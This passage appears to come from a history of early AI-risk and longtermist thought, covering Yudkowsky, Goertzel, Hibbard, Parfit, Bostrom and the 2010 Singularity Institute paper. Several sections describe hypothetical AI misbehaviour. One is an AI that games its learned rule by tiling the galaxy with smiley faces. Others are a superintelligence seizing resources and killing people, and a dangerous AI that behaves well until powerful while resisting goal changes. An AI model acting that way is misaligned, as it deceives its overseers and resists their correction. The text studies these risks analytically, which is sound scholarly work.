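He presented this as a starting point, not a government. The AI would work out what code humanity would want it to run, and then rewrite itself or vanish accordingly. He thought every other proposal for AI morality lacked this way to correct a mistake. He complained that people who suggested a few great moral principles never asked what would happen if they had chosen the wrong ones.

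He did not think humans should treat each other this way, but he thought a machine needed different precautions. Among humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. A reader may doubt that people would be any happier about being overruled by a superintelligence.

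Burden et al. ask how much agreement is needed before it counts as coherent, a question the method leaves open. Yudkowsky himself also pointed out that someone has to define "volition" well enough to get the AI started, and that different reasonable definitions might lead to different results. In that case the programmers would still be choosing humanity's future, even if they tried not to.

### Why the proposal is not utilitarian

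Unlike a utilitarian AI, whose fixed standard would be total wellbeing, Yudkowsky's AI would have no fixed standard. If reflection would persuade every open-minded person of some moral theory, even utilitarianism, the AI would end up following it. He thought it "quite unlikely" that any single theory would persuade everyone.

The two methods also combine people's interests differently. Suppose seven people would each gain 10 units of wellbeing from a change, and three people who strongly oppose it would each lose 20. The total rises by 10 (70 − 60), so a utilitarian would make the change. Under Yudkowsky's rules, strong and settled opposition can block it. He began to doubt the details of these rules two days after writing them, and left his doubts in the published paper to show that the work was unfinished.

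His main objection applied to any short list of values. If human psychology contains hundreds of drives and an AI receives only ten, the AI will sacrifice the others whenever they conflict with those ten. One of his examples was the overprotective robots in Williamson's *With Folded Hands*. An AI that maximised only happiness would pose the same danger.

The sum over lives does appear in Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting the AI to go well. He wrote that he valued his "friends and fellows", the six billion people then in jeopardy, and also the future of humankind, which he put at "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives". He added that the future might seem far weightier than six billion, but that it would grow from the people already alive, and that at least some of the key decisions were rightly theirs. He also valued love, laughter, fairness and "juvenile mischief". He wrote this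 a year after Bostrom's utilitarian paper and two years after he said he had stopped, so the large numbers came too late to have caused the reversal he described.

### Goertzel's rival goal

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years, agreed with Yudkowsky that designers had to build ethics into the structure of an AI, but disagreed about which ethics. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, published three months before Yudkowsky's paper, Goertzel (2004) wanted a standard for the whole universe that would still apply after minds had changed beyond recognition. He cited a poster called Metaqualia, who had also argued for positions that gave less weight to the future of human beings, on Yudkowsky's mailing list, SL4.

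Goertzel began with "Cosmic Hedonism", the goal of maximising the total happiness in the cosmos, but worried that it might lead to a universe that was one enormous orgasm. He then added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. He admitted that happiness and growth together would probably not preserve humanity, since humans are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging to be transcended". His final version, "Voluntary Joyous Growth", added choice, so that beings could decide their own destiny. If two beings' wills conflicted, however, he would side with the one whose choice led to greater happiness and growth in the universe.

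Under this formula, humanity's survival depends on the weights given to happiness, growth and choice. Suppose a future with humans scores 5, 5 and 10 on these, while a future of happier successors scores 10, 10 and 2. With equal weights, the successors' future scores higher, 22 to 20. If choice counts double, the human future scores higher, 30 to 24.

Goertzel's ethics were closer to utilitarianism than Yudkowsky's, because he wanted to maximise a quantity across the universe without favouring any species. This also left him less attached to human survival, so his position gave a weaker guarantee against extinction than Yudkowsky's did.

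They also disagreed about where values come from. Goertzel accepted that reason alone cannot choose an ethical principle, but thought some principles were "universal attractors", patterns that tend to appear in many kinds of complex system. If he was right, an advanced mind might arrive at decent values by several routes. Yudkowsky thought what people cherish depends on details of human psychology, which a machine would have no reason to develop by itself. Goertzel did not dismiss the danger. He called his preference tentative and wanted much more research on primitive AIs before anyone chose.

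### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 building machines that love us. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what they had learned into more intelligent machines as basic emotions, so that human happiness rewarded those machines and unhappiness punished them.

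Hibbard also criticised the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI in May 2003 and its theory of collective volition in December 2005, according to his web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*. Yudkowsky answered Hibbard's 2001 proposal in a 2006 draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He asked whether a machine built this way would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

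Hibbard made three complaints, and Yudkowsky (2006) replied to them in an email to SL4 and several other lists on 6 June. Hibbard said that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with an Army experiment in which a neural network trained to spot tanks had learned the wrong thing. He also said that a superintelligence would recognise people better than we do, so a picture of a smiley face would not fool it, and that his ideas had moved on.

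Yudkowsky replied to the first complaint that the fault lay in the general method. A system that learns from examples finds some rule that fits them, which may not be the rule its teachers had in mind. His answer to the second complaint is the most important, because Hibbard's confidence in the machine's intelligence resembled Yudkowsky's own mistake of the 1990s. Yudkowsky argued that the AI would be following the rule it had learned, which pictures of smiles would satisfy, so it would not be "fooled". Early on, the AI could not fill a galaxy with such pictures, so nobody would have had reason to teach it that they don't count. By the time it could, the vast number of little faces would outweigh its trainers' frowns.

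He was right that greater intelligence does not by itself replace the rule a machine uses to judge success. But he had not shown that the learning would fail in this particular way, and Hibbard had only sketched the system, so neither could prove his case.

Hibbard's newer proposal let the machine keep learning who counts as human and what makes humans happy, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the earlier one. The new version does allow corrections, but if the machine began to count the wrong things as people, those things would help guide what it learned next.

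They also disagreed about what kind of problem it was. Yudkowsky thought that Hibbard regarded Friendly AI as a fairly easy theoretical problem and the politics as the main issue, and Hibbard did want governments to regulate AI without banning it. Yudkowsky reported in a later post, *Magical Categories*, that Hibbard had accused him of preferring "drama over reason". But in September 2012 Hibbard posted a note called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", and that December he won the institute's prize for the best AI safety paper at a conference and became one of its research associates.

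### The 2006 chapter

Yudkowsky wrote his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic book that Bostrom co-edited, so he was addressing readers who had never heard of SL4. He treated advanced AI as both a possible catastrophe and a possible remedy for other dangers, keeping some of the hope he had in 2000. The editors asked him to quote real people who held the views he was attacking, and he chose Hibbard because Hibbard had published the idea in a journal. He told Hibbard that his own *Creating Friendly AI* was "a legitimate example of what not to do", which is firmer evidence than the 2008 posts that he had abandoned his earlier solution.

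Of the four kinds of reason, the chapter relies mainly on a technological forecast. The question about smiling faces concerns what a machine with a certain design would do, and Yudkowsky expected readers to see why the result would be terrible. The concern underlying the forecast is humanity's survival. In his email he argued that Hibbard's proposal "destroys the world", without mentioning the future people who would never be born.

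The chapter appeared in the email thread's subject line as a paper on "AI and existential risk". Bostrom's term covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so anyone who uses it is already treating the long future as something that can be lost. But the argument about smiling faces does not depend on the size of that future, so a reader who cared only about people alive in 2006 would have had the same reason to worry if the forecast was right.

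## The expected-value case for preventing extinction, 1984 to 2007

The argument that extinction is uniquely bad because of the future lives it prevents came from philosophers who were thinking about nuclear war, not machines. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, which the EA Forum lists in its entry on the book:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population;
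3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Peace is better than a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and that war is better than extinction. Parfit thought most people wrongly see a bigger difference between peace and the war than between the war and extinction. They would be right if only the deaths counted. With 5 billion people alive, the war would cause 4.95 billion deaths, and killing everyone else would add 50 million.

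Parfit believed that the step from 99 per cent dead to extinction was much worse than the step from peace to 99 per cent dead. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so nearly all of human history may depend on the last survivors. If they would have had 100 trillion descendants, killing them would prevent about 20,000 times as many lives as the war had already ended. This reasoning assumes the survivors could recover. If they would probably have died out within a few generations anyway, the war that spared them was almost as bad as extinction.

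Parfit expected both utilitarians and people who cared little for sums of happiness to agree with his comparison. He thought utilitarians would mind the lost happiness, while the others would mind losing the science, art and moral progress still to come.

Rendall, who writes on population ethics at the University of Nottingham, quotes one estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99 per cent of people. He also quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who in 2004 put the cost of extinction, "very conservatively", at $600 trillion, or $100,000 for each of the six billion people then alive, not counting their descendants.

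The philosopher Jefferson McMahan applied the concern for future generations to nuclear policy. During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under Soviet domination or die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, objected that this debate ignored people in other countries and everyone yet to be born. He argued that it was "of the utmost moral importance to ensure the existence of future generations". He concluded that the United States would do better to give up nuclear weapons and defend itself by other means than to keep relying on deterrence.

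McMahan's argument is openly consequentialist and weighs probabilities. Suppose that disarmament would cut the chance of nuclear war from 10 per cent to 2 per cent and raise the chance of Soviet domination from 5 per cent to 25 per cent. If nuclear war is twice as bad as domination, disarmament is a mistake, because it removes 16 units of expected harm and adds 20. If nuclear war is five times as bad, disarmament removes 40 units and still adds only 20. McMahan did not expect the odds to be so unfavourable, and he thought disarmament was already in the interests of people then alive. Counting future generations strengthened the case, because it made nuclear war worse and so justified accepting a greater risk of domination to avoid it.

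By 1986 philosophers had published arguments about extinction that considered future generations and weighed probabilities. Vinge did not use this reasoning when he warned in 1993 that machines might cause physical extinction.

### Leslie and the doomsday argument

The philosopher John Leslie discussed the hazards and the ethics together in *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996). In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called the book excellent and referred readers to it for details of how humanity might end and for the ethics of letting that happen.

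Bostrom also cited Leslie for the doomsday argument, which uses future people in a very different way. It treats each of us as a random sample from everyone who will ever live. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A person picked at random is a thousand times more likely to be the 100 billionth born if the total is the smaller one. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a 1 per cent chance should therefore raise that estimate to about 91 per cent.

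The doomsday argument counts future people to estimate how likely extinction is, not how bad it would be. It is therefore a forecast, one of the four kinds of reason, though it involves no particular technology. Bostrom considered it highly controversial. He thought it might be sound in theory but believed that some of the conditions for applying it to our own case did not hold.

### Bostrom's route into the subject

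Bostrom grew up in Sweden. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), he took a library book of nineteenth-century German philosophy to a forest clearing in 1989, as a teenager, and came away determined to spend his life studying. He studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence for his first degree at Gothenburg, then took postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. In his spare time he emailed and met other transhumanists, and he joined the Extropians in the 1990s.

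In 1998 Nick Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association and published "How Long Before Superintelligence?". The next year he published a paper in the philosophy journal *Mind* on the doomsday argument, a puzzle about probability. He had already written about superintelligence and human extinction, then, before he published a utilitarian case for preventing extinction. His interest in superintelligence came from his transhumanism and his training, and his interest in extinction came at least partly from the doomsday argument.

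He brought the two together in *Existential Risks*, which he first wrote in 2001 and presented that April in Palo Alto at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Leslie, Hanson and Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's main donor, for their comments. He had also discussed the subject with Bill Joy and with Peter Singer, the best-known living utilitarian.

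### The classification in *Existential Risks*

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a recession in one country is local and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal. He defined it as one that could either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

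He divided such disasters into four classes:

- bangs, in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act;
- crunches, in which human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", a society of people with greatly enhanced abilities and much longer lives;
- shrieks, in which people do reach posthumanity, but only a narrow and poor version of what was possible;
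- whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

The definition shows how much of Bostrom's concern came from transhumanism. He would call it an existential disaster if technology permanently stopped advancing and people went on living as they do now for as long as the Earth allowed, though someone who cares only about the survival of the species would not. He also admitted that nobody can say which outcomes are shrieks without first deciding what is desirable.

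Machine intelligence appears in three of the four classes. In a bang, people mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. In Bostrom's example, a machine given a mathematical problem treats a step towards its goal as the goal itself and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The example closely resembles the story about the Riemann hypothesis in *Creating Friendly AI*, and Bostrom referred readers to a 2001 draft of that text for further analysis. In a shriek, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out its faulty goals, or a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on everybody else.

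The whimper is more gradual. Uploaded minds and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so they might evolve far faster than people. Those that spent resources on play or anything else that did not help them compete would lose ground to those that didn't. The most competitive activities might not even involve consciousness, which would lead to something like Good's "zombie society".

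Bostrom ranked the bangs by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, though he meant the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. Engineered viruses came fifth. He thought the popular idea of a war between humans and robots of roughly human ability was extremely unlikely.

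He gave no separate probability for AI. In his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and he thought the subject would deserve very serious attention even at 1 per cent.

### Maxipok

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called Maxipok, which was to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He argued that the negative utility of such a disaster is so enormous that reducing the risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. He did not estimate how many lives were at stake.

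Maxipok can conflict with expected value. Suppose one policy has a 90 per cent chance of an okay future worth 100, and another has an 85 per cent chance of an okay future worth 110. Maxipok favours the first, but the second has the higher expected value, 93.5 compared with 90. Bostrom accepted that there were other moral objectives and presented the rule as a way of setting priorities.

Bostrom contrasted maxipok, his rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential disaster, with maximin, which tells people to choose the action with the best worst case. Since nobody can rule out extinction entirely, the worst case always includes it. Maximin then recommends whatever is best if everyone is about to die, which Bostrom said implies that we should all start partying.

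The reasoning could justify drastic measures. Bostrom imagined that one laboratory had developed advanced nanotechnology, that others would soon follow, and that dangerous replicators were much easier to build than defences against them. If every attempt to persuade a country to accept controls failed, he thought other countries should threaten or use force, and that the need to save humankind would override the usual rule against violating its sovereignty. Yudkowsky feared the same technology, but in 2000 he had refused even to try to delay it.

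Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early, before nanotechnology. He thought people would have to face its dangers at some point whatever they did, while a superintelligence could help with the other dangers by advising on policy and shortening the period between the invention of destructive replicators and the deployment of defences. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The *Plan to Singularity* had put the two technologies in the same order for much the same reason. So although Bostrom was listing AI among the main threats to humanity by 2001, he did not yet favour delaying it.

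### The lives lost each second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated the expected value of preventing extinction, starting with what is lost through delay. Stars are shining on empty space, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people living worthwhile lives. Each year that nobody uses this energy, some of it is wasted.

He estimated the loss from the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

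1. The supercluster contains roughly 10^13 stars, or ten trillion.
2. Future engineers might extract enough energy from each star to run 10^42 computer operations per second.
3. A human brain performs at most about 10^17 operations per second, so the whole supercluster could run about 10^38 simulated minds at once.
4. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 per second.

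For readers who doubted that a person could exist in a computer, he redid the calculation with biological humans instead of simulated ones. If each star supported ten billion of them, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose over ten trillion lives. He said the exact numbers did not matter, only that they were huge. He rejected a much higher published estimate of 10^46 lives a century because it assumed that people could use all the wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to achieving.

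The argument so far seems to imply that a utilitarian should speed up technological progress, because settling space even one second sooner would create more lives than almost any charity could save.

Bostrom then argued that preventing extinction matters far more than avoiding delay, because delay wastes a little of the future while extinction loses all of it. If the resources last a billion years and humanity is otherwise almost certain to survive, a year's delay wastes a billionth of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, as much as ten million years of delay would waste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom put the acceptable delay at over ten million years. If humanity had only a 50 per cent chance of survival, raising it to 51 per cent would justify a longer delay, of nearly 20 million years. He concluded that a utilitarian's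 first, second, third and fourth priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

Yudkowsky had reached the opposite conclusion in the *Singularitarian Principles* by counting the 150,000 people who die every day. On that count, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a delay of about a year, while on Bostrom's count it justifies ten million years. Both men measured delay in lives lost, and they could have disagreed this much even if they had agreed completely about the danger. They differed because Yudkowsky counted a fixed group of people who were dying during the delay, while Bostrom counted people who could live at any time in the next few billion years.

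Bostrom did not name any particular danger in *Astronomical Waste*. AI appears in it mainly as a hope, because a technological singularity might come soon enough to help people now alive. Someone who accepted his whole argument would still need a forecast to conclude that AI was the risk to work on.

### How much the argument assumes

Bostrom thought that many people besides utilitarians should accept his conclusion. They could value friendship, noble character or beauty instead of pleasure, as long as they did not count a person's welfare for less because many others were also happy or because it came later. These conditions could also be relaxed a little. If part of the good came from diversity, which might grow slowly as the population rose, the rest could still be large enough to support the conclusion.

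Bostrom also said that the argument could survive some discounting of future goods, but the length of delay that a cut in risk justifies depends heavily on the discount rate. At a steady rate of 1 per cent a year, each year's delay reduces the value of everything that follows by 1 per cent, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies waiting only a year or two, not ten million. Utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting, since it makes a person's suffering matter less just because it happens later. For them, the same cut in risk still justifies a delay of ten million years, provided that future lives would be worth living. Bostrom called that a weak assumption, because people generally think that most lives are worth living even now.

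Later writers changed the meaning of Bostrom's title. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, notes that writers who use the phrase to support longtermism usually mean what humanity would lose by never settling space, or by settling it badly, rather than by settling it late. The entry cites Carl Shulman, who applied the phrase to extinction by an asteroid. Readers who know only this later usage could easily miss that Bostrom began by arguing for settling space quickly.

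### What people now alive should want

In the last part of the paper, Bostrom left future people out of the sum and asked what follows if our duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist. In practice this leaves the people alive now, because our choices also change which people are conceived, as Shulman later pointed out to Lewis.

If none of the six billion people then alive would live to see the settlement of space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of their lives. Bostrom thought this would be a large disaster, but roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important, but it would not outweigh everything else.

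Bostrom thought it would be overconfident, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong, to put the chance that some people now alive will survive until lives can be greatly extended at less than 1 per cent. A person with a 1 per cent chance of living for a billion years has an expected gain of ten million years, which is 250,000 times the 40 years they would lose to extinction without life extension. The comparison holds only if the later years are worth about as much as the earlier ones. Bostrom admitted that extra money adds little to the wellbeing of somebody as rich as Bill Gates, but he thought that extra healthy life and greater mental powers might not lose value in the same way.

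Living people's own prospects therefore give them a much stronger reason to avoid extinction, but also a reason to hurry, because they may die of old age before the rewards arrive. Bostrom wrote that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict, while someone who counts only existing people has to balance them. He had left this question open the previous year in *Existential Risks*, where he observed that if a good future must include the people now alive, a smooth transition that took eighty years would count as an existential disaster, and so would the daily deaths that Yudkowsky had counted.

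In 2026 Bostrom returned to the interests of people already alive. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and put the world's daily deaths at 170,000. His simplest model of timing assumes that people have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year and that safety work steadily lowers the chance that the AI kills everyone. In this model, people should keep waiting only while each year of safety work lowers that chance by more than roughly the share of people who would die that year but could have been saved if the AI had been built sooner.

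Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year. By his formula, an AI with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone is worth delaying for about nine years, one with a 20 per cent chance is worth delaying for about eight months, and one with a 5 per cent chance should be launched at once. The delay ends when the danger has fallen to about 19 per cent, although another year of safety work would still remove nearly two percentage points of risk. By the total utilitarian calculation of 2003, a reduction that size would justify a delay of around 20 million years.

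Bostrom added that if safety work goes fastest once the finished system exists, the best policy is usually to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also argued that the old, the ill and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Häggström read the paper as a case for acceleration and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

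Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how much his conclusion about timing depends on whom he counts. It does not show that he abandoned his earlier ethics. He explained in the preface that he had planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal perspective as well, but left this for future work, which he admitted might never get done.

### Cost-effectiveness, 2007

In 2007 Jason Matheny presented the argument to risk specialists in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. He argued that preventing even very improbable events could have a high expected value if those events would rule out all future human lives. His worked example was the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to cause extinction.

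Asteroids suit this method because scientists can estimate how often they strike. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a rate of about one impact every 500,000 years for objects at least a kilometre across, or a one-in-5,000 chance per century. If one such impact in a hundred would kill everyone, and a $10 billion programme would halve the danger, the programme would lower the chance of extinction this century by one in a million. Among the 6.6 billion people alive in 2007, that would save 6,600 expected lives at about $1.5 million each, which is a poor use of charitable money. With 10^16 future people included, it would save ten billion at a dollar each.

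Nobody had a comparable record of superintelligences from which to estimate how often they cause human extinction. A cost-effectiveness estimate for AI would have rested on guesses about both the danger and how far spending could reduce it.

### Which came first for Bostrom

Bostrom's concern about AI seems to have come before his utilitarian justification for it. In 1998 he described a superintelligence that turned the universe into park benches, though he doubted that anyone would build such a system. By April 2001 he was presenting badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of human extinction. He published the utilitarian argument, based on a sum over future lives, in 2003.

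But the gap is narrower than it first appears. His 1998 comment showed little alarm, and the 2001 paper, where he first treated the danger as serious, already relied on the enormous negative utility of extinction. By then he had also read Leslie on the ethics of extinction and was in touch with Singer. So he used consequentialist language almost as soon as he was seriously concerned, and only the counting came later. His private beliefs in the 1990s are harder to establish, and a philosophy student then could easily have come across Parfit's comparison.

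Limits on Parfit's personal influence are easier to establish. Bostrom did not cite him in the 2002 or 2003 paper, although Parfit had made famous the 2003 paper's point about which people get conceived. Bostrom did become Parfit's lodger in Oxford, and Ough places him in the house by January 2006, when a colleague moved in. That is more than two years after *Astronomical Waste*.

After 2003 Bostrom, who had come to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow, learned that the computing entrepreneur James Martin planned to pay for research there about the future. Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid to set up Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, with enough money for a few people for three years. According to institute lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner by talking about existential risk and transhumanism, but Ough could find only second-hand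 accounts of the dinner, and Bostrom says there was no single turning point.

*Astronomical Waste* implied that the institute should work above all on preventing extinction. According to Ough, its first years went mainly into the ethics of human enhancement, including an EU-funded project on improving mental abilities. The staff also worked on catastrophic risks, and Bostrom co-edited the 2008 book that included Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. A new institute has to take whatever money is available, so its early projects are an imperfect guide to what its founder thought most important.

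Ough dates the institute's turn towards AI to the early 2010s, when machine learning was advancing again after a long lull. Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). The logic of his sum over future lives, published about a decade earlier, was the same, and Ough attributes the turn to a changed forecast for AI.

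## Rationalist blogs and the first effective altruists, 2006 to 2016

While Bostrom's institute in Oxford was working mainly on human enhancement, Yudkowsky was trying to teach people to think more clearly. He wrote almost every day for Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and from 2009 for *LessWrong*, where readers could publish too. Most of the posts were about probability, psychology and the ways people fool themselves. A few were about ethics, and in one of them Yudkowsky called himself a utilitarian, which is relevant to the claim that the fear of AI came from utilitarian calculations.

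### Torture and dust specks

The most notorious post dates from 30 October 2007, according to a later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks*. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be horribly tortured for 50 years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. The symbols stand for repeated powers: 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Written as ordinary powers, 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes.

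If a speck is even slightly bad, and harms to different people add up, then the specks are worse. Yudkowsky did not give his answer at first. He later wrote that nothing within the limits of known physics could morally outweigh that many instances of anything noticeable, which means he would choose the torture.

Hanson thought this was obvious, but many readers chose the specks. Some said a speck counts for nothing, so any number of them does too. Others thought torture destroys a life in a way that no number of trivial annoyances can match.

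Yudkowsky replied with a chain of comparisons. Most people would rather have one person tortured for 50 years than a googol people (10^100) tortured for 50 years less one second. They would also rather have those people suffer than a vastly larger number suffer very slightly less. Anyone who accepts every such step down to the specks must conclude that the specks are worse than the torture. Avoiding this conclusion requires naming a point at which a tiny reduction in severity outweighs any increase in the number of victims.

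One commenter defended choosing the torture by using the example of blinking. Most people would blink to keep a speck out of their eye, but each extra blink leaves them unable to see for an instant, which raises the chance that a sadist will capture and torture them by more than one in 3^^^3. Anyone who would still blink prefers that risk to the speck, and if 3^^^3 people all accepted the risk, we should expect at least one of them to be tortured. This is a good argument about the risks people will run for themselves, but a weaker defence of choosing one person to bear the whole harm, since people may reasonably care about how a harm is distributed as well as its size.

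People still disagree about the dilemma. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends the utilitarian answer and quotes Torres, who had used the example to attack Yudkowsky's moral arithmetic.

### "Shut up and multiply"

Yudkowsky's best-known slogan, "shut up and multiply", comes from *Feeling Moral*, the book version of a post from January 2008. It offers a choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90 per cent chance of saving 500, with a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain 400, but if the same options are described as 100 certain deaths or a 10 per cent chance of 500 deaths, most choose the gamble. The gamble saves 450 people on average, so Yudkowsky thought it was the right choice under either description. The slogan was his reply to anyone who found this too cold.

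He also applied the rule to charity. A $700,000 fundraiser could pay for one bone marrow transplant or for enough mosquito nets to prevent about 200 children from dying of malaria, at $3,500 per death prevented. Effective altruists would soon make much the same comparison.

Yudkowsky had counted only the 500 people whose lives were at stake. Some readers noticed that the answer could change if they were the last people on Earth, because the gamble would then carry a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If 400 survivors could rebuild civilisation and have 100 trillion descendants, someone who counts those descendants would lose ten trillion expected lives by gambling, and should accept the 100 certain deaths.

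Yudkowsky (2008), in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, defended adding up lives mainly by showing how badly people judge quantities. In one study, people would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In another, people gave far more towards treating one sick child than towards treating a group of eight, although the amount needed was the same. Yudkowsky attributed these results to the brain's failure to multiply, rather than to a moral truth about groups.

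He also argued that the value of saving one person can't depend on how many other people are alive on the far side of the planet, so saving three people is worth three times as much as saving one. He rejected the idea that some values have absolute priority over others. Robots in Isaac Asimov's stories must put preventing harm to humans before obeying orders. But there is always some tiny risk of harm, so a robot that followed this priority strictly would never consider its orders.

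The essay is good evidence that by 2008 Yudkowsky believed in aggregation, one of the two moral premises in Bostrom's sum over future lives. It gives much less evidence about whether he accepted the other premise, that people who might never exist belong in the total. In another early post, he urged readers to prefer saving the world to saving a single life, and told them in brackets to leave posterity out of it. He says he realised in late 2002 that his own project could kill everybody, more than four years before he wrote either post.

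### Tiny probabilities

In October 2007 Yudkowsky also published *Pascal's Mugging*, a puzzle about the dangers of multiplying probabilities by stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill 3^^^3 people, an unimaginably large number, if the victim refuses. The threat is almost certainly a lie. But even if the chance that it is true is one in 10^100, the expected number of deaths is still too large to write down, so by this calculation the victim should pay. Yudkowsky was sure that a sensible person would not pay, but he could not say which step of the reasoning was wrong.

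A more realistic case shows the same difficulty. In the 2008 essay he wrote that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a life is not worth a thousand dollars. If the same sum bought a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^16 future people, it would save an expected 10,000 lives at ten cents each. A person who accepts the second purchase lets a guess about a tiny probability outweigh every other use of the money. The institute's leaders rejected this kind of argument, although some of their supporters did not.

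### Happiness, cryonics and the readers' ethics

Yudkowsky did not think happiness was the only thing worth adding up. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, also from 2007, he rejected replacing scientific discovery with a drug that gives scientists the joy of discovery. In the 2008 essay he said he would rather have people, not machines without feelings, compose music, so that somebody had the joy of composing it. These views fit his 2004 warning that an AI that maximised only happiness would be dangerous.

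He and Hanson also urged their readers to sign up for cryonics. Yudkowsky did so in *You Only Live Twice* (2008), and in *Normal Cryonics* (2010) he criticised parents who did not sign up their children. Comparing the cost of saving each life would not lead to this advice. If freezing a person costs $28,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of working, each life saved costs $560,000, compared with $3,500 for each child saved by mosquito nets. The wish to keep oneself and one's family alive explains the advice much better.

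Yudkowsky expressed the same wish in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan. He said that he wanted to live one more day, that he would still want this tomorrow, and that he therefore wanted to live forever, though he admitted that he could not really imagine himself in a trillion years. But when he explained why people should worry about AI, he gave a forecast that "outcomes are not good by default" and that the people able to improve them might lack an immediate incentive. When Horgan suggested that the Singularity was an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing people.

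In the surveys of *LessWrong* readers that Scott Alexander ran in the early 2010s, roughly three in five respondents favoured consequentialism. More respondents named an engineered pandemic than AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than nine-tenths of humanity before 2100. Accepting consequentialism evidently did not commit readers to thinking AI was the most likely catastrophe. The surveys are weak evidence about what motivated the institute's founders, because respondents chose to take part and the surveys came after the institute's turn to safety.

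### The institute's public case, 2010

The Singularity Institute made its case to newcomers in a short paper. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, began with Good's intelligence explosion. They wrote that the danger was indifference, not malice. People need energy and other scarce resources to survive, and a superintelligent AI might find uses for them that served its goals better than keeping people alive. Five of the paper's eight main premises are forecasts:

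| Premise | Kind | Support given |
|---|---|---|
| AI might reach superintelligence faster than people can develop safeguards | Forecast | Spare hardware could run many copies at once, and human intelligence is probably far from the best possible |
| Many AIs will tend to maximise some goal | Forecast | Steve Omohundro's work on AI goals, and evolutionary pressure |
| A dangerous AI may behave well until it is powerful | Forecast | Being destroyed would stop it from achieving its goal |
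| Powerful AI might arrive within decades | Forecast | Better algorithms, more data and more investment, but no confident date |
| People could build an AI whose goals stay benevolent | Forecast | An AI should reject changes that conflict with its current goals |
| Human extinction would be a catastrophe | Moral | None |
| The values of future civilisations matter | Moral | None |
| Moral change since 1800 has been progress | Moral | The end of slavery |

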